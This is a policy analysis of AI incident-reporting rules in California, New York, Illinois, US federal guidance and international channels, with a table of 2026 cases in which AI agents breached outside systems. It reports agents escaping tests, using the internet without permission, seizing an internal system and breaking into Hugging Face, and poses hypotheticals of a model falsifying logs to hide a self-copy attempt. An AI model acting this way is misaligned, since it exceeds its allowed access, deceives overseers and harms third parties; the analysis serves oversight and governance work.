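California's definition of a reportable incident does not mention where the harm occurs, so it also covers harm in other countries. If an American model helped someone release a nerve agent in Lisbon and 60 people died, the model's developer would have to report the attack to California.

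### Reporting under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. That authority does not have to be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office might not learn of the most urgent cases until the ordinary report arrives two weeks later.

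The state's reporting form has to cover four items:

1. the date of the incident
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A company could fit all of this on one page, which makes it easy to report quickly. But the list does not include the model's name, the cause, the countries affected or what other developers should check. A company that learns more later "may" file an amended report but does not have to. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the law does not call for a root cause analysis, so California could get a prompt report and never find out why the incident happened.

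California's form includes a question about internal use, which is a strength because the EU's duties may not cover unreleased models. The question clearly implies that a model used only inside the company can cause a reportable incident. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

Members of the public can use the same reporting system. The office must review reports from companies, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

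Reports are exempt from California's public records law, but starting on 1 January 2027 the office must produce an anonymised yearly summary that combines details of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The first one may contain little if few events have met the definition. Anonymity will also be hard to preserve because there are so few frontier developers that describing one unusual theft could identify the victim.

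Under SB 53, the office can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. That standard does not have to require reports to California, so the state might not learn of incidents at all. But a developer that made this declaration and then broke the federal standard would be violating state law, even if the federal document was voluntary.

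### What New York and Illinois change

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
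| What starts the clock | The company discovers the incident | The company determines that an incident occurred | The company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Federal stand-in | The office may designate one | The office may approve one | The agency designates any that qualify, but they must include independent audits |
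| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028, for large developers |

The New York entry for what triggers the deadline follows Governor Hochul's description of the deal in December 2025. New York kept the deadline, among other provisions, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it a marked departure from California's law. Davis Polk, another law firm, says the new office will administer the law and enforce some of its provisions, while the state's Attorney General will enforce others.

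The wording of the Illinois trigger matters because companies rarely learn everything about an incident at once. Suppose an engineer finds on Monday that a model has been falsifying its logs. On Wednesday her team works out that the model was hiding an attempt to copy itself, and the following Tuesday a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the 72 hours probably start on Wednesday, when the company has good reason to believe that such an incident occurred, so the report is due on Saturday. If New York's 72 hours start when the company makes its determination, the report there is due the following Friday, six days later.

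From January, California's 15-day deadline will probably matter much less. A large developer that does business in all three states will have to report within 72 hours elsewhere anyway, and it would gain little by delaying its California report. It will still have to report to four offices, though, and send any amended report to all four if it wants their records to match.

Illinois also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement naming a main contact and two substitutes for official inquiries. These contacts are a modest version of the focal points that countries maintain for disease outbreaks, but the law does not require them to be reachable at night. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that a company had missed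 or played down. However, audits do not begin until 2028, and they will check compliance with the law's safety and transparency rules, not its incident reporting rules.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined $1 million for a first failure to report in any of the three states, compared with about $300 million in the EU. It would probably worry more about damage to its reputation than about a state fine. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

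In California and Illinois, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the penalties apply only to large developers. A new company that had trained a very powerful model but earned $200 million a year would break the law by not reporting an incident, yet it would face no fine under either act. Such companies may be few, because training at that scale is expensive, but they are also the most likely to lack an experienced safety team.

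### Whether a state can warn another country

California's reporting section and the Illinois text both allow officials to pass reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but neither expressly lets them send reports to a foreign government. Before sharing a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York borrowed much of its text from California, so its list of permitted recipients is probably similar.

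The two texts do not expressly forbid sharing reports with foreign governments either. But because they list the permitted recipients and make the reports confidential, a cautious lawyer will advise the office to share them only with those recipients. State officials would also have political reasons to leave such sharing to the federal government, which conducts foreign relations.

Suppose an AI agent attacks the power grid in northern Mexico and destroys $1.5 billion of equipment. The developer must report this to California within 15 days. California can then send the report to the federal government, which can warn Mexico and other countries that use the same equipment, but neither is required to. The nuclear convention, by contrast, obliges governments to warn each other.

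Under the 24-hour rule for imminent danger, a company might report directly to a foreign authority. The rule requires the company to tell an appropriate authority, "including any law enforcement agency or public safety agency with jurisdiction", and does not specify that it must be American. If the people in danger were in Monterrey, the company could argue that the appropriate authority was Mexican, though the warning would then come from the company rather than the state.

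### What the federal government has asked for

Federal officials have moved quickly since September 2026, but mostly through promises, demands and guidance. Their documents use the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence".

| Federal measure | What it asks of companies | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, technical controls and board reviews | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on 31 December |
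| October demand | Immediate disclosure of incidents and prompt repair of any harm | No announced penalties |
| Federal reporting process | Early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Under development when last reported, in mid-November |
| Key practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Ten steps for preventing, handling and reporting incidents | Published, voluntary |
| November advice to agencies | Nothing; it offers leniency to companies that report cyber incidents | A recommendation |

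The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord in late September, and President Trump called it "morally binding". It contained no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five dated commitments. None of them requires the companies to report incidents, although an auditor could make an incident harder to hide.

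Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a real government website. Shortly afterwards, on 9 October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose such incidents and presented this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

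The consequences of ignoring the demand are unclear. The task force did not name a penalty or explain how it would enforce the rule, and its statement is not a statute. A company that wants federal contracts or goodwill still has a strong reason to comply, and this pressure may work better on a few well-known developers than a $1 million fine. It could also fade if the president or the political mood changes.

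The task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, who is in charge of the planned reporting system, was still working on standard protocols with the companies in mid-November, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent.

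*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), the most detailed federal text, appeared the next day. The national standards institute (NIST), the electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote it for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its ten practices include designing technical controls and shutting down unwanted activity, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

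The guide introduces the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and so compromises the limits its operator set. An event can qualify without hurting anyone and, as Hoefer points out, without affecting anyone outside the company. An agent that breaks out of a test and enters another company's servers would easily qualify. The states would usually require a report of such a break-in only if it injured someone or caused catastrophic harm, or if the agent had also deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way.

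The federal definition is also narrower than the state one because it excludes actions that an operator or attacker directed. If criminals stole a model and used it to kill someone, the developer would have to report the theft to California, but it would not be a control incident under the federal definition. The guide would therefore be a poor substitute for the state laws on its own. Michael's system is a better candidate because its planned scope includes hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

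More guidance is likely. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. NIST plans to update its general guide to handling cyber incidents, and to work on how developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users should share information and divide responsibility.

In November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It then urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cyber vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

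Accounts differ on who would benefit. Emergent describes the offer as relief for AI companies that disclose their own incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, says it is for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks. The second reading fits better with the task force's interest in banks and energy companies. Under that reading, a bank that reported an agent breaking into its network would have some protection, but the agent's developer would not have a safe harbour. Either way, agencies can decline the advice, and it does not bind the states.

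### The dispute over federal override

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order to fight state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. He argued in the order that fifty different sets of rules would make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. That summer, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

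The three states use essentially the same definition, and few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the argument about fifty sets of state rules is fairly weak for incident reporting. Companies can reasonably complain about different deadlines and having to write to four offices about one event, but that is a reason to combine the forms. California and Illinois already offer to accept an equivalent federal standard.

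An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Overriding one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote that US reporting requirements still rested largely on state rules, and that New York's and Illinois's were due to begin on schedule.

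The effect of a federal override on other countries would depend on what replaced the state laws. A ban on state rules with no replacement would remove the only clear legal duties in the United States to report these incidents, and foreign governments would have to rely on whatever companies chose to tell the federal government. A federal duty with the same scope would improve on the present arrangement, because reports would go directly to the government that can warn other countries.

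## Warnings between governments and the role of AI safety institutes

The EU and US state laws do not require officials to warn foreign governments about an incident, so any such warning is voluntary. Several governments are now trying to arrange these warnings in advance.

Rival powers have another reason to talk, because an accident can look like an attack. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills, and the agent escapes and gets into the network that runs the cranes at the Chinese port of Ningbo. The port's security staff see an intruder in their control systems, operating from rented American servers. They probably can't tell whether it is a US military unit or a test that went wrong. If they assume it is a military attack, China might retaliate against an American port.

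A message from Washington explaining the accident would help, but a government that really was attacking the port could send the same message. Beijing would need details it could check, such as the addresses of the servers and the passwords the agent had stolen. If the port blocked those addresses and the intrusion stopped, the explanation would be much easier to believe. But such details can also show a rival what American models can do and which weaknesses they have found, so officials may leave them out and send a warning that nobody believes.

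A direct line also helps only if the other government answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined the call. The closest precedent for an AI channel is the hotline for cybercrime cases that Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to set up in September 2015. The regular talks around it faded after 2017 as relations worsened.

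Five current efforts could carry warnings about AI between countries, or lead to a system that does.

| Effort | Who takes part | What it offers on incidents | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | Two governments | Direct alerts about serious incidents | Agreed in September; no public sign that it is working |
| Singapore's pilot | Any interested country | Exchange of reports on failures and near misses | A proposal |
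| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Shared alerts about serious incidents | Signed, with no deadlines |
| UN Secretary-General's call | All UN members | A global framework for managing AI risks | A request, with a target of one year |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members | Joint testing and research | Running, but without a formal role in incidents |

### The US proposal to China

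Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the meeting planned for September as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. The Biden administration held a round of talks in Geneva in May 2024.

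According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the first round was treated as a matter of diplomacy and scientific exchange, whereas the two countries' trade negotiators now handle most of the AI agenda. The trade teams already meet often, which gives them a fairly stable channel. This arrangement is why the Treasury Secretary speaks for the United States on runaway AI agents.

After talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters on Sunday 20 September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

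The American proposal left out controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, although the Fudan commentary had predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The omission was probably wise, because a warning system tied to the chip dispute would have to wait for a settlement that is still a long way off. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite accusations of AI theft and a general lack of trust.

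### Whether the September summit produced an agreement

Accounts differ on the result of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended "without a formal AI agreement". A day later, the Associated Press reported that both governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026).

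Timing probably explains most of the difference. Kelly and colleagues last edited their post at 5:50 p.m. Washington time on 25 September. The White House announced the channel at about 11:30 that night in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed it the next day.

The first account is still right in one sense, because neither government has published a signed text on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) mentions the channel in only one sentence, in its seventh item. The two militaries, by contrast, agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

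The two governments described the deal in slightly different words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American wording from the fact sheet.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

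The Korea Times reported that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, uses "AI". The difference may be only branding, but neither statement defines its term. If American officials took "super intelligence" to mean only the most capable models, they might not warn China about an older model that criminals had adapted for attacks, while Chinese officials might expect a warning.

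### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said the countries were setting up a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary of the September deal did not list the testing and human-control work that Bessent described.

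Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on super intelligence, according to the Xinhua account edited by Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. That account does not mention the incident channel.

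The main AI result that Bessent described afterwards, when he spoke to CNBC on 20 November, was the presidents' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel either. Such an agreement could lower the risk of an autonomous counter-attack, but the port in Ningbo would not learn from it who had broken into its network.

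US-China disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. A two-country channel is compatible with that position because it does not restrict what companies may build.

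Work on the channel may be continuing despite the silence about it after Shenzhen. Officials could be settling the details in private, and governments might never announce a working line between their security agencies. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the two governments have not made public

Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes listed three basic matters missing from the public statements:

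- **Threshold:** what counts as an incident that one side should report to the other
- **Staffing:** who would send and receive the alerts
- **Response:** what either government should do after an alert

The threshold matters most for near misses. If a developer stopped its agent at the edge of the port's network, American officials might see nothing to report. But the Chinese security staff could already have noticed the attempt, and would then have to guess its purpose. Bessent's original proposal covered incidents that "could affect national security", which would give each government a lot of room to decide that an embarrassing failure did not qualify.

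His reference to each government's own models leaves another gap. Anyone can download some of the best Chinese models and run them anywhere. If a criminal group in a third country used one to attack American hospitals, it is unclear whether Beijing would be expected to send an alert, or whether it would know anything useful.

Part of the staffing problem is inside Washington. Bessent negotiated the channel, while Emil Michael is designing the federal reporting process for companies. A warning about Ningbo would have to go from the developer to Michael's system, and then to whoever runs the channel to Beijing. The public statements do not explain how this would happen, and a delay of a few hours at either step could make the warning much less useful.

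According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the United States and China lack shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without these, one side could still misread a technical failure as an attack. A Chinese official who received a vague alert about "an incident involving a US model" would not know whether to disconnect a network, wait for more details or treat the message as a cover story.

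Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. This seems sensible, and the two sides could begin with test messages and accounts of old incidents that are already public, such as the Hugging Face breach, to find out which details the other side needs. But Chan warns that distrust could hinder the work.

The channel's main strength is that it involves only two governments. They can agree faster than two hundred could, and most of the leading models are developed in their countries. Its narrowness is also its main limitation, because the public statements do not require either government to warn anyone else. If an American AI agent damaged equipment that ports in China, Brazil and Portugal all used, the United States could keep its promise by telling only China.

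### Singapore's proposed pilot

Singapore has proposed a more open arrangement. *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 24 September a minister, Tan Kiat How, named incident reporting among the subjects on which countries with different rules could find common ground. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) reports that in October, at a closed-door meeting during Singapore's annual cybersecurity conference, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report more quickly when AI systems carry out cyberattacks and breaches.

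Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made the full proposal on 28 October at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Finland and Norway. He argued that lessons from serious incidents should not stay within one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Singapore had already endorsed a call on 21 September for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents and for UN members to consider an international institution.

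EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes a voluntary pilot in which interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and the details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test them, and decide whether a larger scheme was workable. Any exchange would have to respect security and commercial secrets.

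The reports would come from governments, businesses and others that use AI. Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, who may never hear about failures in their customers' offices. The pilot would also accept near misses and events that no law requires anyone to report.

It would suit the hospital case well. If Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique had all joined, the nurse in São Paulo who caught the wrong label could report it, and Brazil could share her report with the other two countries two weeks before the overdose. The US-China channel would almost certainly not cover the same event.

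The pilot would have weaknesses too. A nurse can describe the label but cannot see the agent's logs, so someone would still have to get the cause from the company. Businesses may also see little benefit in reporting their own mistakes, and goodwill was not enough for the American railway scheme. Governments could reduce this problem, though, by starting with public hospitals and agencies they run.

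Finland and Norway responded politely in a joint statement, promising that experts from interested countries would meet to consider ways to make AI safer and more secure. They gave no timetable and did not say that the pilot had been accepted or would go ahead. The experts could start with the OECD's framework, which already has categories and fields that they could test on real reports.

### The Paris Call

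On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration launched by French president Emmanuel Macron. The countries include France and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

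The Call is more useful than its short list of countries suggests because companies also signed it. Much of the delay in warnings between governments comes from waiting for a company to tell its own government and for that government to tell others. If OpenAI or Anthropic alerted the French and Canadian governments directly, the warning could arrive even if the US government had not decided what to do. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, so a firm promise to warn the affected country promptly would have made a difference.

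The Paris Call makes no such firm promise. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, which is why the safety group cited in The Next Web's headline considers it ineffective. A company could share an alert three months after a breach and still claim to have kept its word. The signatories also have no common definition of which incidents are serious enough to require an alert.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A warning system without them would miss many of the most capable models, and it could not rely on the US or Chinese government to make a company hand over information. Those who don't sign at first sometimes join later, as the United States did with the Paris Call, a similar French declaration on cyberspace. It stayed out in 2018 and signed in 2021 under a new president.

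### The UN Secretary-General's call

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

The UN's main advantage is its broad membership, which includes Brazil, Portugal and Mozambique as well as the United States and China. Countries that only buy AI systems need warnings as much as those that build them, but the smaller arrangements mostly leave the buyers out. In 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI to give diplomats somewhere to negotiate, but neither is responsible for passing on urgent warnings.

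A year is very short for a global agreement, especially since Trump, speaking in Shenzhen four days earlier, had opposed global rules. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to do most of the persuading. States could agree on a limited duty to notify each other much sooner than on independent oversight. They adopted the nuclear convention quickly, but only after Chernobyl had frightened most of Europe.

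### The network of AI safety institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024, leaders at another summit in Seoul agreed to connect such institutes.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The EU takes part through the AI Office.

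Some of these bodies have since dropped "safety" from their names. In 2025, the British institute became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December, the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom took over as its coordinator.

Members have mostly worked on how to test models in comparable ways. Three early exercises show what this involves:

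| Exercise | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | An open model from Meta, on knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in how institutes set up a test can change its results |
| June 2025 | Two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking data, fraud and cybersecurity | Testers need to read what an agent did at each step as well as its final score |

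These skills would be useful after an incident. If an agent escaped from a test in California, institutes in London, Tokyo and Singapore could try to reproduce the failure on other models and tell their governments whether those models had the same weakness. They would need to describe the conditions precisely, which they have practised in the joint exercises.

### Whether the network has a role in incidents

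When the UK government announced the plan for the network in Seoul, it said the institutes' cooperation could include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", but this did not become a formal task. The network's mission statement of November 2024 describes it as a technical forum with four areas of work: research, testing, common guidance, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development.

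Neither document requires members to notify each other of incidents, or sets up a line for urgent messages, a list of out-of-hours contacts or rules for handling a company's confidential report. The network's new name, with its emphasis on measurement and evaluation, suggests that it has moved further from handling incident warnings. An engineer in London can still call a colleague in Tokyo, but the Japanese government cannot rely on receiving warnings this way.

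There is still a good case for giving the institutes this job. Their staff can judge whether an account of a failure makes sense, which a diplomatic duty officer usually cannot. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Some institutes have also handled sensitive company information together. In late 2024, for example, the American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. That experience should make it easier for them to warn each other early about problems they haven't confirmed and ask for a check. A technical channel may also survive political quarrels better than one between leaders.

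Most of the institutes cannot force a company to tell them anything. The AI Office can demand information under the EU AI Act, but confidentiality rules limit what it may pass on. The British and American institutes have depended on voluntary agreements for access to unreleased models. If the UK institute told nine other members about a failure that a developer wanted to keep quiet, that developer might give it less access next time. This gives the institute a reason to share less, even when its staff think others should know.

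An institute can also be part of the incident. In July 2026, a model that the British institute was testing attacked a real software project. An institute in that position would be reporting on its own mistake, so other members would need a way to get the facts from someone else.

Membership is the hardest of these problems to fix. China set up its own counterpart to the institutes in 2025 but was not a founding member of the network, so the network could not have warned the port in Ningbo. Brazil and Mozambique were not founding members either. In the hospital case, the AI Office could pass a warning to Portugal, but the hospital in Mozambique that used the same agent would have to learn of the problem some other way.

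## What was reported when AI agents breached outside systems in 2026

AI agents got into other organisations' systems several times in 2026, though the intrusion at the port of Ningbo was invented. These breaches were the first real test of the reporting rules, and most happened while someone was testing or training a model.

The table covers seven cases. The stray visa applications were not a break-in, but they prompted the White House to demand immediate disclosure of AI incidents. A dash marks missing information, which the company may have published elsewhere.

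| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Authority told | Victim told | Public told | Rule and official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, by the victim; EU AI Office by 8 September, by OpenAI | Noticed it first; heard from OpenAI on 20 July | 16 July by the victim; 21 July by OpenAI | EU AI Act, disputed. EU sent requests for information; California found it below its threshold |
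| OpenAI's agent and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Same email | 24 September, by the government | No dedicated AI law. Taskforce and rapid review |
| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems | May | — | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | Noticed it first; not told by OpenAI before September, researchers say | 12 May as an attack; 11 September as OpenAI's | EU AI Act, if serious enough. AI Office contacted OpenAI |
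| Anthropic's model and three organisations | Summer | — | EU AI Office, date — | — | By Anthropic, date — | EU AI Act, disputed. EU sent requests for information |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | — | — | — | — | Nearly two months later | No clear US federal duty. Response — |
| Anthropic's 20 visa applications | May and August | — | State Department, date — | Same notice | October | No clear US federal duty. White House demanded disclosure of such incidents |
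| UK AI Security Institute's test of an Anthropic model | July | — | The institute is a government body | — | By 18 September | Rule —. The institute published an investigation |

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it told users in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and the next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

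On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network. The two companies compared their findings on 20 July and discovered that they were tracing the same stolen credentials, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

OpenAI informed the victim within one day of seeing the alert and the public within two, but its staff had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from a test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later.

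OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July problem did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications with each other. On 6 July, OpenAI told the supplier of the affected software about the flaw its agents had exploited. Security teams have reported software flaws to suppliers for decades but have no comparable habit of reporting misbehaving agents. OpenAI's published timeline does not mention telling any authority about the agents at that stage.

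In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts at four services other than Hugging Face during the incident, and at a few more during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. The technical report identifies one of the services only as "Organization 1". A victim may have good reasons to want anonymity, but a foreign government cannot tell from the report whether the organisation is in its country.

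The report to law enforcement may not lead to a prosecution. Fischer and Presta point out that US computer crime law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and it is hard to identify a responsible person when an AI system acts by itself.

### California's decision

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers the law's narrow scope a mistake.

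The law's wording makes the decision easy to understand. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. It is less clear whether the breach fits the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but officials may have thought that acting unnoticed was different from deceiving the developer, or that the behaviour did not show a large enough increase in catastrophic risk.

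OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois, for example, define the threshold in essentially the same way, so if a similar breach happens after their laws take effect in January, the developer may not have to report it in any of the three states.

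### Whether the EU duty applied

OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office by 8 September, when *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) discussed the filing. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the breach, the report was due by 25 July.

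Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Bastians and Herbosch argue that it was reportable. According to Fischer and Presta, the European Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which supports this reading.

Fischer and Presta lean towards the other reading because the Commission's guidance is not binding and the breach arguably caused none of the harms listed in the Act: death or injury, failure of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. They link to Bastians and Herbosch's article in support, but it concludes that this breach was reportable and that only future ones may not be.

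The narrower reading seems closer to the wording of the Act. That could change if someone showed that the breach exposed personal data in violation of EU privacy law or seriously damaged property.

Whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report also depends on whether EU law covers the models involved. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and EU law may not cover such a model. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part. The case for a legal duty is stronger for that version, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and the Code of Practice treats different versions of a model as one.

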